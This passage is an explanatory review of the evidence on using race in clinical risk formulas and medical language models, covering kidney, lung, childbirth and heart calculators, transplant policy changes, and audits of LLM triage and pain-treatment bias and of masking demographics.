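They also give an invented dosing example. Black patients' health is 8 − (t − 4)² and white patients' is 10 − (t − 2)², where t is the dose, so the best doses are 4 and 2. If 80% of patients are white and everyone gets the population-weighted average of the best doses, 2.4, white patients lose 0.16 units of health and Black patients lose 2.56. A common rule set this way is closer to what suits the majority, so the minority loses more health.

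The proof holds only if the recorded outcome is the true one, so it doesn't apply where a disease is under-diagnosed. It also requires that one person's care doesn't affect anyone else's, and that doctors know the real risk in each group. A model has to estimate that risk, sometimes from a few dozen patients. Manski and colleagues add that the race a doctor perceives may differ from the race the patient would have reported in the study used to build the model. This can easily happen with clinical notes, where "Black" may be a nurse's impression.

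Critics dispute which harms are counted, as well as the assumptions. In The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine*, Jones and Cerdeña, who have both written against race-based medicine, object that doctors' use of race lends legitimacy to the idea that race is real. That harms society at large, so adding up patients' health from individual appointments will never capture it. Manski and Mullahy replied that they see using race as a temporary measure, to be dropped once doctors can record factors such as exposure to pollution. Their theorem therefore supports keeping race in a model only where nobody has yet measured the factors it stands in for.

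### Who gains when a cancer model knows race

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, compared models with and without race and ethnicity as predictors. The models predicted whether cancer would return within three years in 4,230 people in Southern California who had surgery for bowel cancer between 2008 and 2013. Doctors could use such a model to decide who needs close follow-up.

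The blind model used facts such as age, cancer stage and tumour type. The main aware model added race and ethnicity and let their effect vary with stage. Khor and colleagues tested each model on patients outside its training data and classed anyone with a predicted recurrence risk of at least 5% as high-risk. They chose this low threshold because missing a recurrence is much worse than an unnecessary scan, but the threshold produced a great many false alarms.

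| Group | Cancer returned | Recurrences missed, blind | Recurrences missed, aware | False alarms, blind | False alarms, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9.5% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 13.8% | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 13.0% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 12.5% | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

("Recurrences missed" is a share of the patients whose cancer returned, and "false alarms" a share of those whose cancer did not.)

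Khor and colleagues found that a model without race missed recurrences two and a half to four times as often in the other racial groups as in white patients. A version that included race was better calibrated for Black patients. They conclude that simply omitting race may lead to worse care for minorities.

Adding race did not help the model find more recurrences overall. The model without race missed 7.2% of them, and the model with race missed 7.3%. In rough patient counts, the model without race missed about 27 recurrences in the three minority groups and 7 in white patients, while the model with race missed about 18 and 17. Adding race therefore shifted around ten missed recurrences from minority patients to white patients. This brought the misses closer to each group's share of all recurrences, which is a real argument for including race, but only for how it distributes misses among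 patients.

The groups were also small. Among Black patients, the fall in missed recurrences from 8.3% to 7.0% amounts to about one person, and the intervals around the two figures are almost the same.

Khor and colleagues then scored each model by weighing the recurrences it found against the unnecessary follow-up, as a percentage of the best achievable result. The race-blind model scored slightly higher overall (65.4% against 64.6%), for white patients (62.7% against 60.4%) and for Black patients (72.5% against 70.9%). The race-aware model scored higher for Asian and Hispanic patients, but for Hispanic patients, following everyone closely would have scored higher than both models. By this measure, the study gives no clear reason to prefer either model, although its abstract presents the results as favouring the use of race.

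Khor and colleagues also gave race a larger role by training a separate model for each group. The AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.68 for Hispanic patients and by the same amount for Asian patients. They attribute these declines to the small samples. A model trained on only 490 patients learns nothing from the data on the other 3,740.

### Large gains in accuracy, small gains in health

A demographic label can greatly improve predictions but change few decisions. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, measured this for three established risk calculators that use race: one for heart disease and stroke, one for breast cancer and one for lung cancer. They applied the calculators to American survey and trial data, then made a race-blind version of each by averaging its predictions over the racial groups.

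| Disease | Treatment or scan starts at a risk of | Patients with the same decision either way | Gain from race per 10,000 people | Benefit of the blind model per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease and stroke | 7.5% | 98% | 2.0 | 388 |
| Breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 0.49 | 11 |
| Lung cancer | 2.0% | 95% | 1.76 | 158 |

The race-blind versions badly misjudged risk for some groups, for example by underestimating heart disease and lung cancer in Black patients. But using race gave no group more than 17 extra units of benefit per 10,000 people for any of the three diseases. One unit is the value of treating or detecting one person's disease, before subtracting the downsides.

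Most people are far enough from the treatment threshold that a better risk estimate doesn't move them across it, and those who do cross it gain little. If heart treatment starts at 7.5% and including race changes a patient's estimate from 7.2% to 7.8%, treating that patient is worth only 0.003 units, because the benefits and harms of treatment are equal at 7.5%. The invented group B above gained far more, 100 units per 10,000 patients, because its true risk was twice the threshold and couldn't be detected from symptoms.

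Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) had earlier found the same pattern in diabetes, in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*. Diabetes risk differs greatly between groups. According to the Shorenstein Center's summary of the work, Asian Americans in particular are substantially more likely to develop diabetes than white Americans of similar age and weight for height. Including race greatly improved the predictions but again changed few screening decisions.

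Including race in the model helps more when treatment is scarce. If only the quarter of people at highest risk could get heart drugs, the cut-off would be a 12% risk, well above the point where treatment becomes worthwhile. Including race would then add about 80 units of benefit per 10,000 Black patients to the 533 that the race-blind model achieves. People just below this cut-off would miss out on worthwhile treatment, so mistakes about who falls below it matter more.

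Coots and colleagues assumed that the race-aware calculators were correct. Manski proved that, under that assumption, using race can't reduce the total benefit, so the paper's figures measure the size of the gain but can't test whether there is one. Coots and colleagues warn that with label bias, a race-aware model might make errors worse. Their race-blind models were simple averages, and a model trained without race from the start might recover part of the loss from other facts.

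Findings about screening may also apply poorly to diagnosis. Screening thresholds are set so that people near them have little to lose whether or not they are screened. A language model that fails to suggest sickle cell disease in a patient with severe pain makes a more harmful mistake. But a diagnosis usually draws on more evidence than a risk calculator does, which leaves less for a demographic label to add. The finding that the gains are small is well supported for preventive care but untested for most of what medical language models do.

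### Models that use the label badly

Including a group label can harm the group it describes. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) proposes a minimum standard for using personal attributes: every group that supplies the information should get predictions at least as good as those from a model that doesn't use it, and no group should get better predictions by claiming to be another.

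One study trained nine models on each of six clinical datasets, with attributes such as age, sex and HIV status as inputs. The usual method is a logistic regression that adds a fixed amount to the score for each attribute. With this method, at least four of the six datasets had at least one group whose error rates were significantly worse than the standard allows.

Adding age and sex to a model for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, lowered its error rate across 1,152 patients from 20.4% to 19.4%. The error rate fell most for women under 30, from 38.1% to 26.8%, but rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. These increases represent about three more errors among the women and one among the men, so neither increase means much on its own, although Suriyakumar and colleagues saw similar effects in patients the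 model had not been trained on.

An artificial dataset shows how giving a model patients' sex can reduce total errors while making predictions worse for one group. In the dataset, every young man and older woman is ill, and every young woman and older man is healthy. A model that ignores sex and calls everyone healthy makes 50 errors. A model that uses sex, but can only add a score for sex to a score for age, can't represent this pattern. Its best attempt makes 24 errors, all on young women whom the first model classified correctly.

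A separate term for each combination of age and sex would solve that problem, but it would leave fewer patients to learn from in each combination, and Khor's separate models failed for that reason. Suriyakumar and colleagues found no technique that worked for every dataset, and they recommend testing each model on each group.

They applied that test to race in a model that predicted death among 2,066 intensive care patients with kidney failure. Including race and sex reduced the model's overall error rate by 1.4 percentage points, but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men in the "other" category. The range of these effects in the paper's text differs from the range in its table, so their exact size is uncertain. Men in the "other" category would have received more accurate predictions if they had reported any other race.

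These results don't contradict Manski's proof, because the models used estimates and a restricted formula instead of known risks. But they show that the proof's conclusion may not hold for a model a hospital can build. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest using the blind model for the groups that the label harms and the aware model for the rest. They advise including race only where there is evidence of a gain, but still collecting it to check how well the model works for each group.

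### Losing the record of inequality

Deleting demographic references from a language model's pretraining data removes a whole subject from what the model can learn, whereas removing race from a risk calculator removes only one input. For example, "Black patients received less pain relief than white patients with the same injury" would become "patients received less pain relief than patients with the same injury", which no longer describes a racial disparity. Research on pulse oximeters and dark skin would lose its meaning in the same way, as would Obermeyer's study of the cost-based program.

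A doctor might ask such a model why Black women in the United States are less likely than white women to get breast cancer but, as Coots and colleagues note, 40% more likely to die of it. The model's training data would have covered tumours, screening and insurance, but not how any of them differ between these two groups. Nor could a hospital learn from the model that a device or a scoring system has a history of failing some of its patients. Masking loses much less of this information, since a user can still ask the model about such failures.

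Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that ignoring groups hides past and present discrimination, which makes it easier to attribute today's gaps to innate differences. They did not test deleting demographic references from training data, but their argument applies to it. A model told about a survival gap between groups will explain it using what remains in its training data, and it can't suggest unequal treatment as a cause if that data never mentions it.

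Standard fairness tests would probably not reveal the loss. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 sets of test questions for bias in language models and found that 32 assumed a fair model treats all groups alike. A model with no information about any group could score very well on those 32. Their own tests include questions that require knowledge of how groups differ, such as which ones are overrepresented in an occupation, and questions where the right answer is to treat everyone the same. A developer who deletes demographic references would need medical questions of both kinds to find out what information the model has lost.

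## What happened when medicine took race out of its own formulas?

Since about 2020, American medical societies and hospitals have removed race from several formulas that doctors use to assess kidney function, lung function, childbirth and heart risk. These formulas affect the care of millions of people, so the changes are the best real-world evidence on the effects of deleting a demographic input. There are three ways to remove race. A laboratory can drop the race term and leave the rest of the formula unchanged. Statisticians can refit the formula, recalculating its other numbers from data without race. Or doctors can replace race with a measurement that makes it unnecessary.

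Masking demographic references for a language model that has already been trained resembles dropping the race term from a formula without refitting it, because the model learned its other associations with those references present. Retraining on edited text resembles refitting the formula. The comparison is limited, however. The current kidney formula has three inputs that together reveal little about race, and a statistician can refit it in seconds and check it against measured kidney function. A training corpus contains many proxies for race, retraining is very expensive, and developers have no single measurement that shows whether the new model is right.

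### Kidney function

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly is slow and costly, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In older studies, Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. One widely used formula therefore multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.21, and its 2009 successor multiplied them by 1.159.

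The 2021 formula, given in *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research*, uses only creatinine, age and sex:

eGFR = 142 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

S is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. The 2009 formula has the same form, with slightly different numbers and the extra multiplier for Black patients.

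The choice of formula can decide when a patient starts to earn waiting time for a transplant, which in the United States requires a GFR of about 20 or less. For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6, the formulas give these estimates:

| Formula | If he is Black | If he is not |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 21.5 | 18.6 |
| 2009, race term dropped | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race | 19.7 | 19.7 |

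Under the old formula, a Black man with this blood test result had to wait until his kidneys got worse, but he could start at once under both race-free versions.

*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared the estimates with measured GFR in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, to find out which version is most accurate. The table shows the median errors.

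| Formula | Black participants | Other participants | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| With race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| Race term dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| Refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

Refitting did not and could not shrink the difference in error between the groups. A formula that uses only creatinine, age and sex gives the same estimate for any two people who match on all three. If the true GFRs of matched people in the two groups differ by 7.6 on average, the errors will also differ by 7.6, whatever coefficients the formula uses. Refitting only changes how the error is divided between the groups. Black people made up 31.5% of the data behind the new creatinine formula, and when Inker and colleagues varied that share, the errors shifted from one group to the other but the difference stayed the same.

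These figures partly support both sides of the dispute. The old multiplier was too large. It raised the typical Black participant's estimate by about 10.8, from 7.1 too low to 3.7 too high, when a rise of 7.6 would have made the error equal in the two groups. But without a multiplier, estimates from creatinine are too low for Black patients on average. Differences in body size and muscle explain only part of this, and the rest is unexplained.

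Inker and colleagues note that underestimating kidney function could bring Black patients earlier diagnosis and treatment, but could also label healthy people as ill and rule out drugs that are unsafe for weak kidneys. Other patients face the reverse risks because the refitted formula overestimates their kidney function. Since they are the majority, the new formula lowers the estimated number of American adults with chronic kidney disease from 29.6 million to 26.9 million, according to *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*.

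A task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended the refitted formula for all US laboratories. According to *CYSTATIN C*, the European laboratories' federation still supports the 2009 formula but without the separate values for Black patients, on the grounds that Black people are a smaller share of Europe's population. This keeps the estimates accurate for most Europeans, but all of the error falls on Black Europeans.

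Replacing creatinine avoids much of this trade-off. The kidneys also filter the protein cystatin C, whose blood level does not seem to depend on race after accounting for kidney function. When Inker and colleagues combined the two markers in a race-free formula, the difference between the groups shrank, and more than 90% of estimates in each group came within 30% of the measured value.

*Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from several studies. With creatinine alone, 82.6% of estimates for Black participants and 87.2% for other participants were within 30% of the measured filtration rate. With cystatin C alone, the figures were 85.3% and 85.7%. The formulas were therefore about equally accurate for both groups when they used cystatin C, though not very accurate for either. The cystatin C test also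 costs more than the creatinine test, and fewer laboratories offer it.

Yan and colleagues point out that the formulas' ordinary errors are at least as large as the effect of the race term. That is a good reason not to rely too heavily on any one patient's estimate. Across a group, however, random errors largely cancel out, while the race multiplier shifts every Black patient's estimate in the same direction.

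### The transplant waiting list

In mid-2022, the national transplant network banned race-based kidney estimates for new listings. The ban didn't help people who were already waiting, so in January 2023 the network told transplant programmes to review their lists and correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old formula had delayed, according to The Markup's *Is the Patient Black?* (2025).

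A national policy to correct for race-based kidney function estimates gave more than 21,000 transplant candidates credit for additional waiting time, averaging 1.7 years. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* reports that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The researchers compared transplant rates before and after the change, using national records from January 2022 to June 2025.

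Donated kidneys are scarce, so moving one patient up the list normally makes someone else wait longer. But *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026) reports that other patients' odds of a transplant did not fall. This doesn't prove that the policy harmed no one. Rohan Khazanchi, one of the researchers, cautioned that an increase in available kidneys during those years may explain the result.

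The extra transplants are also evidence about the effect of restoring lost waiting time, which is a separate step from changing a formula. HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* reports that the gains have since levelled off. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, told the outlet that the policy repaid a historical debt and that getting onto the waiting list remains the main obstacle.

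Twelve Philadelphia health systems agreed to stop adjusting for race in four tools, covering kidney function, lung function, birth after a caesarean and anaemia in pregnancy. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that 721 patients moved onto or up the kidney transplant list after the systems adopted the race-free equation, and 63 of them received kidneys in 2023. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) presents the 63 transplants as a result of the change. Some of those patients would probably have received a kidney anyway, but nobody can say how many without a comparison group.

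The correction did not reach everyone it was meant for. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital. Of these, 109 regained waiting time, with a median gain of 1.7 years, and 104 lacked the old blood tests needed to prove when their kidneys had failed. Khazanchi worries that the policy favours people who had regular care over those who "just get really sick really fast". The programmes also needed to know which patients were Black, so they could not have found the people the old formula had harmed if hospitals had deleted race from their records as well.

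The transplant network has also removed race from the index that scores donated kidneys, which used to rate a kidney as riskier if the donor was Black. The 2024 revision removed the donor's hepatitis C status too. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* reports that after the revision, the share of Black donors' kidneys that surgeons transplanted rose from 66.9% to 71.5%, while the share for other donors rose from 70.1% to 72.1%.

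The improvement for Black donors' kidneys was smaller than the new scores alone would predict. The number of these kidneys in the worst category fell from 1,519 to 770. If surgeons had kept transplanting kidneys in each category at the old rates, they would have transplanted about 76% of Black donors' kidneys. Instead, the transplant rate for these kidneys fell in all four categories, although two of the declines could have been due to chance. Surgeons see more than the score, and they may have had other reasons to refuse some of the kidneys it now rated more highly.

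### Lung function

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out, and how fast. Software compares the result with the value expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and for decades the comparison also used race. The NYC Health Department's *NYC Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms (CERCA) Program Evaluation* (2025) explains that the equations assumed Black people have 10% to 15% less lung capacity than white people, and Asian people 4% to 6% less. In 2023, the American Thoracic Society recommended a race-neutral equation, which in effect averages the values for different groups.

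Suppose the old equation predicted 3.6 litres for a Black man and 4.2 litres for a white man of the same age and height, and the new one predicts 4.0 litres for both. If the Black man blows 3.0 litres, his result drops from 83% of the predicted value to 75%. If the white man blows 3.3 litres, his result rises from 79% to 83%. With a cut-off of 80%, the change of equation moves the Black man from healthy to impaired and the white man from impaired to healthy.

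Classifications of real patients shifted in the same directions. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* reports that the new equation increased the number of Black patients classified as having restriction, meaning unusually small lung volumes, by nearly 40%. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* reports that race-neutral equations moved up to 19% of Black participants into a more severe class of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease common in smokers.

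A worse lung function result can lead to earlier diagnosis and treatment, and to higher disability payments. If the new equation were used throughout the United States, annual disability payments could rise by about $1.1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Lung Function Assessments* describes a successful campaign to change the American Medical Association's impairment guide, which affects compensation for injured workers.

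But a worse result can also limit a person's treatment and job options. According to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, lung tests can affect chemotherapy doses, bone marrow transplants, insurance premiums and jobs such as firefighting. Under the new equation, about 750,000 more Black adults could fail the firefighting standard and about 1.3 million more white adults could pass it, though most of these people will never apply. Surgeons who see race-neutral results are also less likely to recommend removing a lung tumour from a Black patient, which may spare some patients a dangerous operation but deny others a cure.

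Lung equations are harder to check than kidney formulas. Researchers can measure GFR directly, but they can define normal lung function only by testing people who seem healthy. If polluted air or poor childhood nutrition has already damaged many Black people's lungs, a separate norm for Black people hides the damage. But if healthy people in different groups differ in build, such as in trunk length relative to leg length, a shared norm will make some healthy people look ill.

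Supporters of the change can point out that removing race has not reduced accuracy. According to *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, adjusting for race does not improve predictions of illness or of complications after surgery. Race-specific equations were also no better at explaining breathlessness or damage visible on chest scans.

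The choice between the two equations can still cause harm even though they are equally accurate, because they make about the same number of mistakes but on different people. The usual measures of accuracy, such as AUC, average over every possible cut-off, while an employer or a benefits office uses only one. At a fixed cut-off, the race-neutral equation detects more of the Black patients who are ill but also flags more who are healthy. Among white patients, it detects fewer who are ill and flags fewer who are healthy.

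### Childbirth and heart disease

Doctors have used a calculator since 2007 to predict whether a woman who has had a caesarean could give birth vaginally next time. The original version roughly halved the predicted odds of success for Black and Hispanic women. If it gave a white woman a 70% chance, it gave an otherwise identical Black woman about a 54% chance.

Part of the recorded difference may have come from the hospitals, because staff decide when to stop a labour and operate. The score could also discourage women from attempting a vaginal birth. The NYC Health Department cites a survey of certified nurse-midwives, roughly a fifth of whom reported that the score served to talk women out of trying or to stop them. In 2021, the calculator's developers refitted it without race and ethnicity and added a history of chronic high blood pressure.

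New York City's health department set up a coalition of hospitals in 2021 to end race adjustment, and seven of its hospital groups worked on this calculator. By late 2023, none of them used the old version, but only three had installed the new one. Two discouraged its use and two reported that staff seldom used it, so the coalition shifted its focus to how doctors discuss the choice with patients. Two health systems reported fewer caesareans overall, but they had also made other changes, so the drop is weak evidence of the effect of removing race.

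Removing race from heart disease risk calculators could mean less treatment for Black patients. The older American calculator usually gave them a higher risk than other patients with the same test results, which made them more likely to qualify for cholesterol-lowering statins. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* raises the concern that this led doctors to prescribe statins disproportionately to Black patients. But if their risk is in fact higher, the extra prescriptions prevent heart attacks.

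The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, published in 2023, leave race out. They add kidney function, estimated with the refitted formula, and doctors can include a measure of how deprived the patient's neighbourhood is. PREVENT therefore replaces some of what race stood for. It also uses newer data and estimates lower risk for most people of every race, so a Black patient's lower score may have little to do with the removal of race.

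### How far the change has gone

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) described a growing number of medical specialties and institutions moving away from race-based tools. Dozens of tools still use race, according to Oza. In a brief published by CHCF, a Californian health foundation, the Digital Medicine Society found that California has a "long tail" of lesser-known race-based tools in records software, laboratory ranges and hospital protocols, with no consistent inventory of them.

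Progress has depended heavily on cost and professional guidelines. By November 2023, all six New York groups working on kidney function had switched, but only one of the three working on lung function had, and only in some of its hospitals. Many old spirometers have the race-based equation built in, and hospitals that serve poor patients struggled to pay for new machines. Two of the health systems had also waited for the American Thoracic Society's recommendation. By 2024, eight institutions had taken on lung testing, and the Digital Medicine Society reports that five were still planning the change.

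The Markup reports that many physicians and hospital systems are fighting to keep race-adjusted tools. David Jones, a historian of medicine, told the outlet that many of these tools began as "a well-intentioned progressive effort to do well by Black patients". Opponents of the new kidney formula argued that it would not resolve disparities in kidney disease, but Vanessa Grubbs, a kidney specialist who supported the change, sees the extra transplants as evidence that it reduces some of them.

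Most of the other evidence shows how many people changed category, not whether their health improved. When the New York coalition's first phase ended in late 2023, most members were still evaluating the effects, and the few results they shared were mostly anecdotal. The transplant figures are the main exception, but they come from a policy that also credited patients with years of lost waiting time.

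Deleting demographic words from medical texts that still contain the old formulas would damage the formulas without refitting them. "Multiply by 1.159 if Black" would become "multiply by 1.159 if", and a model that learned this rule might apply the multiplier to everyone.

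## Does hiding demographics from a trained model work better?

Masking avoids that kind of damage because it removes references only from the cases a trained model is given and leaves the training text unchanged. The model still learns the old kidney formula intact, along with the arguments against it. A doctor can also put a masked reference back, which nobody can do with one that a developer deleted before training.

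Masking can reduce bias only if the demographic label affects a model's output. Researchers measure this effect with counterfactual tests, and the results vary a lot by task.

### How much models react to the label

In the largest test, nine language models assessed 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the models made more than 1.7 million recommendations, which occasionally changed with the patient's background. The researchers, led by Mahmud Omar, also ran each case with no background. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the same cases without labels. For some LGBTQIA+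 groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as was clinically justified. They also recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients labelled as high-income, while often recommending basic tests or none for those labelled as low-income.

In other triage tests, models also tended to rate a case as more urgent when it named a minority group. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, gave 120 real emergency cases to five open models, including Llama 3.3 and Google's medical model MedGemma. They changed descriptions such as "47-year-old male" to "47-year-old Black male" or "47-year-old White male" and asked for a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Depending on the model, the level differed between the Black and white versions in 6.2% to 10.6% of comparisons. The Black patient was rated more urgent in 462 of the 574 comparisons that differed,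 whereas random variation would have split them about evenly.

The researchers then built teams from five copies of one model. The copies assessed the case separately, read some or all of each other's answers over two rounds, and passed their assessments to a final step that made the decision. The bias remained, even though developers often build such teams on the assumption that working together averages out individual mistakes. In 57 of 60 team runs, the average decision was more urgent for the Black version, and in the other three there was no difference.

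The effect is consistent but small. Across the 20 combinations of model and team structure, the average gap ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 of a triage level. A gap of 0.05 means that about one patient in 20 moves up a level, after subtracting those who move down. All 60 runs used the same 120 cases, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 independent tests would be. The models were about equally accurate for both versions, though most were slightly more accurate for the Black version because they tended to underrate urgency and the label raised their ratings.

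*Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) found larger gaps when sex was combined with race. GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average triage level of 2.38 and white men 3.05 for the same cases. None of the seven models tested rated white men as the most urgent group. Because this runs against the usual disparities in medicine, Lee and colleagues suspect that it came from developers' efforts to make models behave well. But OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant bias.

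Given how human doctors have treated Black patients, pain treatment is where one would most expect a model to be biased against them. Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard (2026), in *Beyond Binary Audits*, note that the older model GPT-3 showed a small bias, refusing pain relief to Black women with a probability of 26.6%, compared with 24.8% for white men. When they gave GPT-4o-mini the same kind of cases, the probability of refusal was about three in a million, too low for any meaningful difference between groups. Doses still varied, but once the cases included clinical risk factors, the differences between groups were small in all but one of the setups tested. The answer options had a larger effect. Adding a medium dose, with the case unchanged, lowered the models' agreement with an expert's dose by 21 percentage points on average.

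The broadest audit of pain management found almost no differences by race or sex. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in 24 configurations. They varied the patient's race across four groups and sex across two, and compared each patient with a white man who had the same case. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The few differences that survived a weaker correction, within a single model, favoured Black patients.

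That total makes the null result look stronger than it is. Young and Matthews used only six cases for 672 of the comparisons, so even a perfectly consistent difference could not have produced a p-value below 0.031. Those comparisons had almost no chance of remaining significant after the correction. The other 714 used 50 cases written by a clinician and are much more informative. In 237 of the 238 that concerned pain severity, they could rule out a difference of more than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less precise. In an earlier part of the study, which used four models and the six cases, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

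The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. One configuration gave the white man the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers, and another did so in 93%.

Some results do show bias against disadvantaged groups. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an audit of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested lower pain medication needs for women and recommended hospital transfers more often for uninsured patients. The size and direction of the biases varied by task and model, so a hospital can't assume that a model with no bias in pain treatment has none in triage.

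Some audits count random variation as bias. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added an opening with the patient's race and sex to 150 medical exam questions. Across six models, 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) differed from the answer to a version without demographics. But Young and Matthews cite work in which six models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their decisions when researchers reran the same prompt. The added opening also gave an age, which defaulted to 45 when the question did not supply one, even if the patient was a newborn. And since Purkayastha and colleagues picked the questions at random, sex may have been relevant to some of them. The 20.3% is therefore an upper estimate of how often a race or sex label wrongly changes an answer.

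### What masking does to the answers

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested masking in emergency triage. The researchers swapped the patient's gender and counted how often the triage level changed, then repeated the test after removing the name, age and gender.

| Model | Levels that changed, gender shown | Levels that changed, gender masked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
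| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

Differences in the models' randomness make it misleading to compare masking's apparent success with Gemini to its apparent failure with the other three. Once gender is masked, the "male" and "female" versions of a case should be identical, so any remaining changes in a model's answers must come from its own randomness or from words the masking missed. Gemini almost always gives the same answer to the same text, so nearly all of its original 11.7% change rate was a reaction to gender. DeepSeek changes its answer about 12% of the time even when the text is identical.

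The direction of the changes shows that masking helped DeepSeek too. With gender shown, about 8.2% of cases changed in one direction and 3.8% in the other, a ratio of 2.15 to 1. After masking, the changes split evenly between the two directions, while their total number stayed the same.

Masking demographics slightly reduced Gemini's agreement with the reference triage levels, from a weighted kappa of 0.598 to 0.584, where 1 is perfect agreement. Nemotron's kappa fell from 0.436 to 0.208, which would make it too inaccurate to use for triage. Removing age may account for part of that drop, since age is relevant to how urgently a patient needs care. A hospital that masks race and sex does not need to remove age as well.

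Telling a model to ignore demographics is simpler than masking them, but it works less well. In the same study, a fairness instruction raised GPT-4.1-Nano's rate of changed answers from 9.9% to 38.1% and Mistral's from 12.7% to 34.3%. Wang and colleagues warned every model copy in their teams about stereotypes and asked it to make the same decision regardless of the patient's group, but the racial gap grew in 17 of 20 combinations. The warning may draw the model's attention to the label it is supposed to disregard.

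Masking also has to happen early enough. When Wang and colleagues hid race only from the final step of each team, the gap moved by no more than about 0.02 of a triage level, and not consistently towards zero. The final step still received five assessments from copies that had read the patient's race, and the numbers in those assessments were already biased. The written explanations didn't reveal this bias. In a rerun that asked two of the models for reasons, the final triage level differed between the Black and white versions in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those pairs mentioned race.

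When every copy received the case without race, accuracy hardly changed. The gap necessarily disappeared, because the two versions of the case were then identical. If a hospital uses one model to summarise records and another to recommend treatment, the software must therefore mask the records before the first model reads them.

Wang and colleagues prefer showing the team several racial labels to showing it none. They gave one copy of the model the white version of a case, others the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions, and the last a version without race. When every copy could read all the others' answers, the final gap between the copies given the Black and white versions was 67% to 94% smaller than the gap in the ordinary teams' decisions. But the final step again used a version without race, and accuracy did not clearly improve over hiding race from every copy.

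### Who is the patient when the case doesn't say?

A model gives the same answer to a masked case whichever group the patient belongs to, but that answer may suit some groups better than others. If the model treats an unlabelled patient as a white man, every patient gets the answer it would give for a white man.

Like a blind model, a model given a case with the demographics masked should predict an average of the answers for each group. But it learned how much to weight each group from patients whose descriptions leave out their group, and those patients are not a representative sample, because writers tend to leave out race when the patient is white.

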